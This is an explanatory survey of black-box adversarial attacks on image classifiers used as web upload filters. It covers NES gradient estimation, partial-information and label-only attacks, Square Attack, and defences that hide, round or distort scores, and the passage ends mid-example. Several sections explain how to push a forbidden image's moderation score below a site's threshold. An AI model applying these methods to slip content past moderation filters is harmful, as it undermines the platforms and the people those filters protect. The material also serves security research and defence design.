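# Adversarial attacks on deep networks inside web applications: what attackers can do with partial information

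## Background: how a deep network sits inside a web application

A deep network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing the numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the multipliers in those layers, which are called weights. Web applications use such networks to sort what people upload. For example, a marketplace blocks pictures of weapons, a photo site tags beaches and dogs, and a bank compares a selfie with an identity card. An adversarial attack on such an application is an attempt to feed the network an input that produces a wrong output.

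Adversarial attacks are older than the current networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates early instances to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that altered inputs could fool simple spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks, but it required access to the model itself. Someone who attacks a web application usually has only an upload form and whatever the site shows in return. This raises the questions of why such partial information can be enough to find an input that the network gets wrong, and when a real deployment, with its image resizing, upload limits and penalties, meets the conditions that an attack needs.

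### One photograph, from upload to verdict

Take a photo-sharing site that forbids nudity and graphic violence. A user picks a photograph, and the browser sends the file to the site's server. Up to this point the user controls everything: each pixel, the file format, the account, the time of the upload. (Some services run the network in the browser itself, and then the visitor holds the model too.)

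The server first preprocesses the file. A phone photograph has millions of pixels, but an image classifier may accept only 299 by 299 pixels, so the software decodes the file, shrinks it, and may also crop or recompress it. The user cannot change these steps and seldom knows them in detail, but they determine how much of any carefully made change to the image reaches the network.

The network may well belong to another company. Cloudinary, which stores and processes images for other firms' websites, offers a moderation option that relies on Rekognition, the image-analysis service of Amazon's cloud division AWS. OpenAI also offers a moderation model, which its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes as a derivative of GPT-4o, a large model that handles text and images. The network can therefore be anything from a small classifier to a model derived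 from one that powers a chatbot. The person uploading the photograph cannot see the network's weights and usually is not told which company supplies it.

The network outputs a set of numbers. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns one overall flag, a yes or no for each category of harm, and a score for each category. The site's own software then decides what to do, usually by comparing the scores with a threshold. By default, Cloudinary rejects an image when the score in any category exceeds 0.5. One sample configuration in AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* sends an image to human reviewers when the confidence for any forbidden category reaches 75 per cent, and another sends them a random 5 per cent of all results. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their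 own policy, under which they might filter the content, ask a person to review it, or act against the account.

Finally, the application shows the user a result, which often reveals little about the network's output. The site may publish the photograph, reject it for breaking the rules, or simply acknowledge the upload. The threshold discards most of what the network computed. For example, if a site rejects photographs that score above 0.5, users see the same result for a score of 0.49 as for 0.01. The threshold also helps the attacker, who only has to get a forbidden image's score just below it.

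Both the model and the threshold a site applies to its scores can change. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that rules built on particular scores may need recalibration. The site can also change its threshold at any time without telling anyone.

### The model and the service around it

Besides manipulating the picture, an attacker can attack the rest of the pipeline, since all of it is software on a server. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay first published in 2020, Schneier (2023) expects most attackers to target the ordinary software. Researchers had built a toy turtle that an image classifier mistook for a gun. Schneier points out that an intruder who broke into the system could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", and no improvement in the network would prevent it. He compares this with cryptography, where attackers mostly exploit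 the badly secured computer that runs the cipher rather than the cipher itself.

NIST makes the same distinction, leaving attacks on the platform to conventional cybersecurity and limiting its taxonomy to attacks on the learning system. These include poisoning, which tampers with a model's training, and evasion, which changes the input to a finished model, as an upload form lets an attacker do.

Schneier argues that attackers have reasons to choose evasion even if breaking in is easier. An attacker who sends crafted inputs is using the system as its owners intended, which is much safer than intruding on a network, and the method could scale better than hacking computers one at a time. This argument is especially strong for an upload filter, because every user can reach the form without having access to the server.

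The surrounding service also makes attacks harder. Most research attacks a standalone model, but *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) stresses that in practice a manipulated input has to pass every layer and filter of a larger system before it reaches the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that algorithmic defences have done little for security in practice because real deployments often violate the assumptions behind them. Success or failure against a standalone model is therefore weak evidence of what would happen on a website. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) also reports that attackers mostly choose simple tactics.

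### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misjudges it. Researchers usually define "slightly" as a limit on how much any one pixel value can change. This limit is called the perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon). If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.05 lets each value rise or fall by up to 0.05, which is nearly 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

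A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, state the task as follows: given an image x, a target label and a bound ε, find an image x′ that the model assigns to the target label, such that

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| < ε for every pixel value i.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a specific wrong label. When a model has a thousand labels, getting it to label a dog as a specified object is much harder than getting it to choose any label other than dog. When a filter has only two outcomes, allowed and forbidden, the two kinds of attack are the same.

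The bound is a convention that makes experiments comparable, and a proxy for the real requirement that the image keep its meaning for people. Real attackers do not have to respect the bound. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter may not mind adding visible speckle or a border, as long as viewers can still tell what the picture shows.

It seems odd that changes this small should matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with the simplest possible model, a linear one, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

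score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each input by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs.

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has three values per pixel, hence 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 inputs. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001 and let ε be 0.05. One input on its own then moves the score by about 0.00005, which is nothing. All of them together move it by

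0.05 × 0.001 × 268,203 ≈ 13.4.

The shift in the score is slightly smaller in practice, because a pixel that is already fully black or white cannot be pushed past that limit. Many classifiers convert a score into a probability with the S-shaped logistic curve, where a shift of 13.4 is enough to raise the probability from about 0.1 per cent to about 99.9 per cent. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the cap on each pixel stays the same.

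Random speckle of the same strength does almost nothing, so the attacker's advantage comes entirely from knowing which way to push each input. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the speckle's expected effect is zero because the upward and downward pushes cancel. If all the weights in the example have the same size, the remaining effect is typically about 0.05 × 0.001 × √268,203, or 0.026, which is about 500 times smaller than the coordinated change.

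The attacker doesn't need to know every direction. With equal weights again, an attacker who guesses 60 per cent of the directions right and 40 per cent wrong still keeps a fifth of the full effect, a shift of about 2.7. Because there are 268,203 directions, even this partial knowledge produces a hundred times the shift of random speckle, which could be enough to push an image near the threshold across it.

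Deep networks are not linear, and how far the linear example applies to them is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough, partly because designers make them that way so they are easier to train. If the assumption behind this argument held, an image and its adversarial version would lie within one region where the network is exactly linear. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. The two images lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. NIST mentions a different possible explanation, that networks rely on image features that do not match human perception. The linear example still shows that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but why deep networks in particular fail is not settled.

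### How much the attacker sees

In the linear example, an attacker can read the right directions from the weights. For a deep network, the corresponding information is the gradient, which lists, for each input value, how much the score would change if that value rose a little. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe what comes back. Each input sent, together with any answer, is a query. NIST also recognises grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

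The user of the photo-sharing site has a limited form of black-box access. In slides on attacking content filters, Carlini (2021) lists the obstacles an outsider faces: a limited number of queries, an unknown network and unknown image processing. The difficulty also depends on what each query returns, which varies considerably between services.

- All scores. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of its 13 categories. Only six of them apply to images, and an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in the rest.

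- The top few scores, or the partial-information setting. A general image labeller may know thousands of labels, and its operator has no reason to return them all. The label detection service of Google Cloud returns ten labels by default, each with a score. In the extreme case the attacker sees only the first label and its score.

- Labels in order, without scores. Ilyas and colleagues give Google Photos as their example: the application attached labels to a user's pictures, and an attacker could see which labels appeared and in what order, but no numbers.

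- A single decision. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, mention a face-recognition service that reports only a match or a mismatch. An upload form that accepts or refuses a picture gives away equally little.

- No answer at all. Suya and colleagues illustrate this case with malware that has to get past a victim's scanner which the attacker cannot query. A web counterpart would be a site that thanks every uploader in the same words and quietly passes suspect pictures to a reviewer.

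The first two levels allow what NIST calls score-based attacks. The label-only setting covers ordered labels and single decisions, and attacks that use only the final label or decision are decision-based. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) judged that attackers have access to labels more often than to probabilities, and that labels carry less information about what the model has learned. Suya and colleagues consider access to only the top few scores the most likely situation for an attacker facing a commercial interface, yet of the 164 attacks they collected, published up to 2023, only the one by Ilyas and colleagues was designed for it.

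Some products fall between these levels. Google Cloud's explicit-content detector, described in *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, rates an image in five categories, each on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". These ratings are coarser than scores, but an attacker can still see when an image moves from one to the next. AWS's *detect moderation labels* sets a default minimum of 50 per cent confidence, below which Rekognition returns no label. An attacker can therefore track the confidence while an image still looks forbidden, but not once it looks mostly harmless.

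The same network can also provide more information to a developer than to the developer's users. In these examples, the developer who pays for or signs up to the service receives the scores, while users may see only a refusal. But OpenAI's endpoint is free to any developer, within rate limits, so an outsider who correctly guessed that a site relied on it could get from OpenAI the scores that the site withholds, though not the site's threshold or preprocessing.

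## Attacks that use confidence scores, even incomplete ones

An attacker who sees scores can measure the gradient without knowing the weights. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly and submits the image, then lowers the same value by the same amount and submits it again. The difference between the two scores, divided by the distance between the two pixel values, approximates one entry of the gradient:

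gᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here F is the score the attacker wants to change, x is the image, eᵢ is an image with a 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, and h is a small number. This is called a finite difference.

This formula needs many queries because images have many pixels. InceptionV3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 labels of the ImageNet collection, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so its gradient has 268,203 entries. *ZOO* (2017), an early attack built on the formula, notes that two queries per entry make 536,406 queries for one full gradient. At 20 milliseconds per query, that takes about three hours, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradients. *ZOO* therefore updates small batches of pixel values at a time, starting with the ones that seem to matter most. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues estimate that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet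 classifiers needed millions of queries.

### Random directions instead of single pixels

Ilyas and colleagues cut this cost with natural evolution strategies (NES), an older general-purpose optimisation method that changes all pixel values at once, at random. The derivation starts by replacing the score of the image with the average score of many slightly noisy copies:

J(x) = E[F(x + σu)]

E stands for the average, u is a noise image whose values come from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. When σ is small, J and F have almost the same gradient. The advantage of J is that its gradient needs no derivative of F. If π(θ|x) is the probability density of drawing the noisy copy θ = x + σu, then J(x) is the integral of F(θ)π(θ|x), and x appears only in π. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of its logarithm, which for normal noise is u/σ. Hence

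∇J(x) = E[F(x + σu)·u] / σ.

In practice, the attacker submits noisy copies, multiplies each noise image by the score that its copy received, and averages the results.

Taken literally, this works badly. All the copies receive nearly the same score, and that shared part multiplies random noise and adds nothing but more noise. Ilyas and colleagues remove it by using every noise image twice, once added and once subtracted. With k such pairs, the estimate is

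ĝ = (1/2kσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ.

The bracket divided by 2σ is again a finite difference, now along a random direction. The estimate is therefore roughly the average of (g·uᵢ)uᵢ, where g is the true gradient, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same work. This average weights each direction by the slope of the score along it, so a direction along which the score falls gets a negative weight.

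The attacker then changes the image by a projected gradient step:

x ← clip(x + η·sign(ĝ))

The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, η is the step size, and the clipping moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the bound. The attacker then estimates a new gradient at the new image. In laboratory tests, Ilyas and colleagues used 25 pairs, or 50 queries, per estimate, with σ = 0.001 and η = 0.01. An attacker who has to upload files would need stronger noise, because one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is about 0.004, and saving a noisy copy in that format would round away most of the noise.

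### Why a poor estimate is enough

The quality of a gradient estimate is usually measured by the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) gives the expected squared cosine for k perpendicular random directions in d dimensions as k/d. The directions in NES are not exactly perpendicular, but random directions in 268,203 dimensions very nearly are. With 25 directions, the expected squared cosine is about 25/268,203, which makes the cosine about 0.01.

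A random noise image typically has a cosine of 0.002 with the true gradient, ignoring sign, and the attacker needs one pair of queries to find out whether adding it raises or lowers the score. Each further pair improves the estimate slightly, and the gains accumulate over the steps. The median attack in the 2018 experiments took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50, which is enough to measure 5,775 directions. If the gradient stayed constant throughout, the combined estimate would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

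In the linear example from the background section, with equal weights, a cosine of 0.15 means getting about 56 per cent of the signs right. Pushing every pixel value by 0.05 in the estimated direction would then shift the score by about 1.6, compared with 13.4 for perfect knowledge, which would change the classification only in a fairly close case. Deep networks are more fragile. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took the true gradient signs of an ImageNet classifier, kept a random 20 per cent of them and replaced the rest with random signs, so that about 60 per cent were right overall. After a single step of 0.05 in that direction, the network misclassified more than 60 per cent of 1,000 images. The test was untargeted. A targeted attack has to shift the scores further, but it also takes many steps instead of one.

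The true gradient changes during the attack, so the figure of 0.15 is only a rough guide. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps, so what the attacker learns at one step is still useful at the next but out of date after a few dozen. This change matters less than it might seem, because the attacker uses each estimate immediately, at the same image where they measured it.

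The choice of 25 pairs is also arbitrary. More pairs give a better estimate but leave fewer steps for the same number of queries. Cheng and colleagues proved that, for smooth convex functions, these two effects cancel in their bound on the total number of queries. Deep networks are not convex, so this result is only a heuristic for them.

*Prior Convictions* also shows that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. But attackers know that successive gradients resemble each other, and that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient entries. Ilyas and colleagues compared NES with an attack that uses both facts, running untargeted attacks on InceptionV3 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. NES failed on 22.2 per cent of images and the other attack on 4.6 per cent. On the images where NES succeeded, it needed 1,735 queries on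 average, while the other attack needed 703.

### When the target's score is missing

So far the attacker could read the score of any label. Suppose instead that a service returns only its top label and that label's score, and that the attacker wants it to label a photograph of skiers "dog". The attacker can't start from the photograph and gradually raise the score for "dog", because the service returns only "skiing" and its score. The network may also have computed a tiny score for "dog", but the attacker never receives it and so can't tell whether a change to the image raises it. The attacker could lower the score for "skiing", but that would lead to whichever label is nearest, which may not be "dog".

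The algorithm of Ilyas and colleagues starts at the other end, with a photograph that the service already labels "dog". It then turns the dog into the skiers while keeping the label:

1. Move every pixel value of the dog photograph to within 0.5 of the corresponding value in the skiing photograph. The result is a crude mixture of both pictures, and "dog" must still be visible in the output.

2. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score with NES and move the image uphill, x ← clip(x + η·ĝ), so that the score rises. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign here, which would lower it.)

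3. Check whether "dog" is still among the labels returned. If it has disappeared, try a smaller step. If even the smallest allowed step fails, go back to the previous image, loosen the bound slightly, and tighten it in smaller increments from then on.

4. Otherwise tighten the bound by 0.001, which forces the image closer to the skiers, and repeat from step 2. Stop when the bound has reached ε and "dog" is the top label.

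Tightening the bound tends to lower the "dog" score because it removes more of the dog from the image. Raising the score before the next step lets the attacker tighten the bound further while keeping "dog" in the output, so there is always a score to work with. "Dog" must stay in first place throughout if the service returns only one label, but it can fall as low as tenth if the service returns ten.

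With these settings, this detour takes at least 22,500 queries, even without setbacks. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 rounds, and each round needs 50 queries to estimate the gradient.

### The 2018 results

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attacks on an InceptionV3 network that classified 78 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. They picked 1,000 test images at random, gave each a random target label, and set ε to 0.05.

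When the attacker saw all 1,000 scores, 99.2 per cent of the targeted attacks succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top label and its score, 93.6 per cent succeeded, with a median of 49,624. Hiding the other 999 scores thus made the attack take about four times as many queries and succeed slightly less often. Hiding the last score, which responds to small changes in the input, had a much larger effect. With labels alone, the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

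Median query counts do not show how many queries the most difficult images need. In the 2017 version, Ilyas and colleagues reported a mean of 24,780 queries for attacks with full scores. This is more than twice the median reported later, which suggests that a minority of images needed far more queries than the rest. The 2017 version also tested the partial-information attack with the top ten scores visible, which succeeded on 95.5 per cent of images with a mean of 104,342 queries.

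The test conditions favored the attacker in other ways. The network received exactly the pixel values the attacker had computed, queries carried no penalty, and attacks with full scores could use up to a million queries per image. The results show how much an attacker can learn about the gradient from a score, but they don't show that anyone could send 50,000 variants of one picture to a website.

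### Skiers labelled "dog"

The same group also tried the algorithm on Google Cloud Vision's general image labeller, a commercial service. In a short post, *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), the group, LabSix, said this was, to its knowledge, the first targeted attack on a commercial classifier in the partial-information setting. The service was harder to attack than InceptionV3 because it had thousands of labels and published no list of them, the number of labels returned varied by image, and the scores did not behave like probabilities.

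The original photograph showed skiers, and the service gave it labels such as "skiing" and "ski", but not "dog". The researchers started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like the skiers but received the labels "dog" at 91 per cent and "dog like mammal" at 87 per cent. The next labels, "snow" at 84 per cent and "arctic" at 70 per cent, still described the winter landscape.

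The demonstration proved that the method can work against a service whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know, but little else. The researchers chose the single pair of pictures themselves, and one success can't show how often the attack would fail. They didn't report how many queries it took. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, which is twice the limit in the InceptionV3 experiments. The picture was also harmless, and they sent it to a labelling tool whose operator had no reason to penalize such queries.

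An untargeted example in the 2017 version is closer to what someone evading an upload filter would want. The service's labels for a photograph of a rifle included "weapon" and "firearm". The researchers lowered the highest score of any gun-related label, again with a bound of 0.1, until the original label disappeared from the output. They didn't need to start from a photograph of another class, because the first query returned the scores they wanted to lower.

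Untargeted attacks usually try to reduce the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of the runner-up. A service that returns its top few labels with their scores reveals both. The partial-information algorithm solves a problem that mainly targeted attacks have. An attacker trying to evade a filter that reports a score for forbidden content would not need it, even if the filter stops reporting the score below 50 per cent, as Amazon's Rekognition does by default. If the site rejects images that score above 50 per cent, the attack has succeeded by the time the score disappears.

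### What score-based attacks achieve now

The 2018 figures are out of date. The strongest attacks that rely on scores alone now use random search instead of estimating a gradient. They make a change, keep it if the margin shrinks, and otherwise discard it. The best known is Square Attack, which changes the image in square patches. Using patches fits the earlier observation that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient entries, so pushing a whole patch in one direction wastes little effort.

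Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran several attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. NES succeeded on 99.3 per cent of images with an average of 1,406 queries, and Square Attack succeeded on all of them with an average of 74. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, ran Square Attack against three other networks with at most 2,500 queries per image. The share of images classified correctly fell from 100 per cent to 1.6 per cent for WideResNet-50, 3.1 per cent for RegNet-Y and 15.1 per cent for MaxViT-T.

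Newer designs seem somewhat more resistant. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 29 query-based attacks and found ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 harder to fool than ResNet-50 and the older VGG-19. But the difference is modest against the best attacks. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, used Square Attack to fool ViT-B/16 on 97.9 per cent of images with only 1,000 queries per image. The most efficient attacks in Zheng and colleagues' comparison combine scores with a surrogate model that the attacker owns.

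In untargeted attacks on the same network, NES needs 1,406 queries and Square Attack needs 74, a 19-fold reduction. Comparing 74 with the 11,550 queries reported in 2018 would overstate the improvement, because the 2018 figure is for targeted attacks, which are much harder. None of these experiments attacked a moderation model like OpenAI's. They used research classifiers, mostly with 1,000 labels, which returned exact scores and received the image unaltered.

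Some recent attacks drop the small limit on how much each pixel can change, as a real attacker might. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers 1 to 2 per cent of the image with a few slanted rectangles and uses the scores to place them. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) searches over written instructions for an image editor and uses the classifier's scores to choose between the edited images. Both attacks still need scores to tell whether the last change helped.

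Others try to keep the altered picture natural by producing it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Simply adding NES to the diffusion model doesn't work well. In a toy experiment in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), NES estimates from 8 queries per step fooled the classifier in only 10 per cent of runs, because each diffusion step pulled the sample back towards its original class.

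The interfaces that these attacks need are still common. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that vision services often return the top few confidence scores. According to *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), most commercial interfaces return probabilities and hide only the logits, the raw numbers from which the network computes those probabilities. Probabilities are enough for every attack described above. The partial-information setting has also spread beyond images. *Caliber* (2026) describes commercial language models that return the log-probabilities of only the most likely outputs.

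### Hiding, rounding and disturbing the scores

Operators can make these attacks harder by returning fewer scores. The 2018 results suggest that hiding most of the scores does little to stop attacks as long as one useful score remains. Hiding all of them is far more effective, and many applications could do so without affecting their users, since a person uploading a holiday photograph doesn't need to see a score. A company that sells moderation to other companies would find this harder, because its customers need the scores to apply their own thresholds. Hiding scores also helps less when any developer can get the same ones from the model's supplier, as with OpenAI's endpoint.

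Rounding hides small differences. In the linear example, with equal weights and σ = 0.001, the raw scores of the two copies in an NES pair typically differ by about 0.001. The difference in probability is less than 0.0003, even near 0.5, where probability changes fastest with the score. If the service rounds to two decimals, about 98 pairs in 100 will return the same number twice, and the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker can respond with stronger noise. Making it 40 times as strong would raise the typical difference in probability to 0.01, the size of one rounding step. The finite difference then spans more of a curved function and becomes less accurate, but a poor estimate can still be useful. Random search with large patches changes the score more with each query, so rounding should hinder it less. Coarser rounding hinders the attacker more, and rounding to two values reveals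 only the decision.

Noise has a similar effect, but if the service uses fresh noise for every query, the attacker can reduce it by sending the same image several times and averaging the scores. Halving the noise this way takes four times as many queries. An operator can add noise to the scores or to the image before the network processes it, and either can change the final label. In Dashtbani and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-50, the stronger of two levels of input noise reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 100 to 75.5 per cent, but also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.1 percentage points. Noise on the logits reduced the attack's success rate only to 87.8 per cent, with about the same loss of accuracy.

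These figures are for attackers who ignore the noise. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested attackers who average the results of repeated queries, using a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten labels. Against weak input noise, Square Attack succeeded on 56.8 per cent of images with one query per trial and on 82.7 per cent with ten. The average number of queries per success rose from 48 to 1,829. Noise therefore greatly increased the number of queries the attack needed but didn't stop it, so the protection it gives depends on how many queries the service allows.

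Their own defence multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for each query. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't fall, but the margin also varies for reasons unrelated to the attacker's changes. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 48.5 per cent of the ResNet-50 images. In a milder version on CIFAR-10, with factors between 0.5 and 10, averaging over ten queries raised the success rate from 40.5 to 55.5 per cent.

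Distorting confidence scores can make them less useful even when the top label stays the same. If a moderation model computes a single yes-or-no probability of 0.6, multiplying its logit by a factor between 0.5 and 10 can produce any result from 0.55 to 0.98. A site that rejects images above 0.5 would be unaffected, but one that sends images to human reviewers at 0.75 would do so almost at random. An operator that controls the whole pipeline can avoid this by applying its thresholds to the true scores and showing outsiders only the distorted ones, although such an operator could usually withhold the scores entirely.

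Other defences return misleading scores instead of random ones. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 design, makes the margin appear to grow over certain intervals when it is shrinking. An attacker who keeps only changes that seem to help then moves away from the goal. In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both published the same simple countermeasure, in which the attacker responds to stalled progress by accepting changes that seem to make things worse for a while, then switches back.

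Fu and colleagues' own defence, the Dashed Line Defense, is the closest of these to rounding. It divides the margin into wide intervals. Within each interval, it switches back and forth between a rule that makes the reported margin fall when the true margin falls and a rule that makes it rise. The attacker can't tell which rule produced a given number. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that WideResNet-50 still classified correctly with each defence. Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack in its ordinary form and in three variants designed to get around misleading scores. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across the four.

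| Defence | No attack | Ordinary Square Attack | Most damaging version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Input noise (stronger level) | 95.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| AAA, linear version | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 |
| AAA, sine version | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100 | 72.3 | 60.9 |

Of the four defences, the linear version of AAA looks best until the attacker adapts to it, when it becomes the worst. Input noise appears stable, but it wasn't tested against the obvious attack, which is to average repeated queries. The Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result in these tests, but its inventors also chose the attacks, so its real worst case may be lower.

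Javeri and colleagues compute, for each query, a set of scores whose apparent gradient points away from the true one. This cut the success rate of Square Attack on ViT-B/16 from 97.9 to 33.8 per cent without changing any top label. It also distorted the scores more than the alternatives they measured. The total change across all the probabilities averaged 0.58 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise. The calculation requires access to the network's gradients, so a site that rents its model from another company could not add this defence by itself.

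Defences that change only the scores leave the final label as it was, so they do nothing against an attacker who uses only the label, as both Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues acknowledge. At best, they make an attack as difficult as it would be with no scores at all. Attacks without scores are harder, but they sometimes succeed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports successful label-only attacks on commercial image labellers, in tests that included Google Cloud Vision.

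## Attacks that see only the final decision

An attacker can't tell from a single decision, such as a refused upload or a failed face check, how close the picture came to the other outcome, but can estimate this by submitting many slightly different pictures and comparing the decisions. Label-only attacks differ mainly in how the attacker chooses those pictures and how much information each decision provides.

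### A score made out of labels

Ilyas and colleagues got around the missing score by building a replacement for it. Take the skiers and the dog again, and suppose that the service returns only its top label. The attacker holds a mixed picture that the service labels "dog", adds random speckle to it many times over, submits all the copies and counts how many keep the label. If nearly all of them do, the picture lies well inside the range of images that the service calls "dog". If only half do, it is close to the edge. The proxy score is the average result over n copies:

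Ŝ(x) = (1/n) · Σ R(x + μδᵢ)

Here δᵢ is a noise image with values spread evenly between −1 and 1, μ is the strength of the noise, and R is 1 if the copy keeps the label "dog" and 0 if it doesn't. When the service returns an ordered list of k labels, R is k minus the position of "dog" in the list, so a higher position earns more points. (Taken literally, that rule gives 0 instead of 1 for a top place when k is 1. This shifts every score by the same amount, which makes no difference to a method that uses only differences between scores.)

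The rest of the attack is the partial-information algorithm from the previous section, with Ŝ in place of the "dog" score. Each reading of the score now takes n queries, and a gradient estimate needs many readings. With 50 copies per reading and 50 readings per estimate, for example, one gradient would take 2,500 queries. In the InceptionV3 test, 90 per cent of these attacks succeeded, with a median of 2.7 million queries, about 54 times the median for an attacker who also sees the top label's score. At 20 milliseconds per query, that many queries would take 15 hours for one image. The group ran this version on 100 images instead of 1,000, so the success rate could easily be off by six percentage points.

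Most of those queries are wasted. Deep inside the "dog" range, every copy keeps the label, so the share stays at 1 whichever way the attacker moves. The share varies only near the edge, and even there the method reduces n answers to a single number and discards which copies kept the label. That information indicates where the edge runs, because the copies that lost the label all lie on one side of it.

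### The decision boundary

Think of every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, define the boundary around an image through a number S, which for an untargeted attack is the margin from the previous section with its sign reversed. The attack has succeeded where S is positive, and the boundary is where S equals zero. A label-only attacker can't observe S but can observe its sign:

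φ(x′) = +1 if the model gives x′ a wrong label, and −1 otherwise.

Any unrelated photograph will give φ = +1, but the attacker needs an image that still looks like the original, which is much harder to find. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that already has a wrong label and move it closer to the original, as the partial-information algorithm did with the dog.

"Closer" can refer to the largest change to any single pixel value, which is what ε limits, or to the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by about 0.026, or nearly 7 of the 255 brightness steps, gives a Euclidean distance of 10. An attacker limited only by Euclidean distance can instead change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

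Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, observe that most label-only attacks combine the same two operations. The first measures the distance to the decision boundary along a given direction. The attacker starts with a misclassified point in that direction, submits the point halfway between it and the original input, and repeats this on whichever half contains the change of label. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two starting points.

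The second operation tests whether a new direction is better than the current one. The attacker already knows the distance to the boundary in the current direction, so they move the original input the same distance in the new direction and submit the result. A wrong label means the boundary is nearer in the new direction. The test takes one query but doesn't measure how much nearer the boundary is.

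### One round by hand

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, a and b, and a filter refuses any image for which 3a + 4b is less than 2.9. The attacker doesn't know this rule. They want to publish the image (0.2, 0.2), but the filter refuses it because 3a + 4b is only 1.4. They also have an unrelated image, (0.9, 0.2), which the filter allows.

The attacker begins with a binary search between the two images. The filter blocks the midpoint (0.55, 0.2), allows (0.725, 0.2), blocks (0.638, 0.2), and so on. After eight queries, the attacker has an allowed image at about (0.70, 0.20), next to the boundary and 0.5 away from the original.

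From there, the attacker tries a small step of 0.05 in each of four random directions, then multiplies each direction by +1 if the filter allows the result or by −1 if the filter blocks it.

| Direction u | Filter's answer | φ · u |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | allowed | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (−0.60, 0.80) | allowed | (−0.60, 0.80) |
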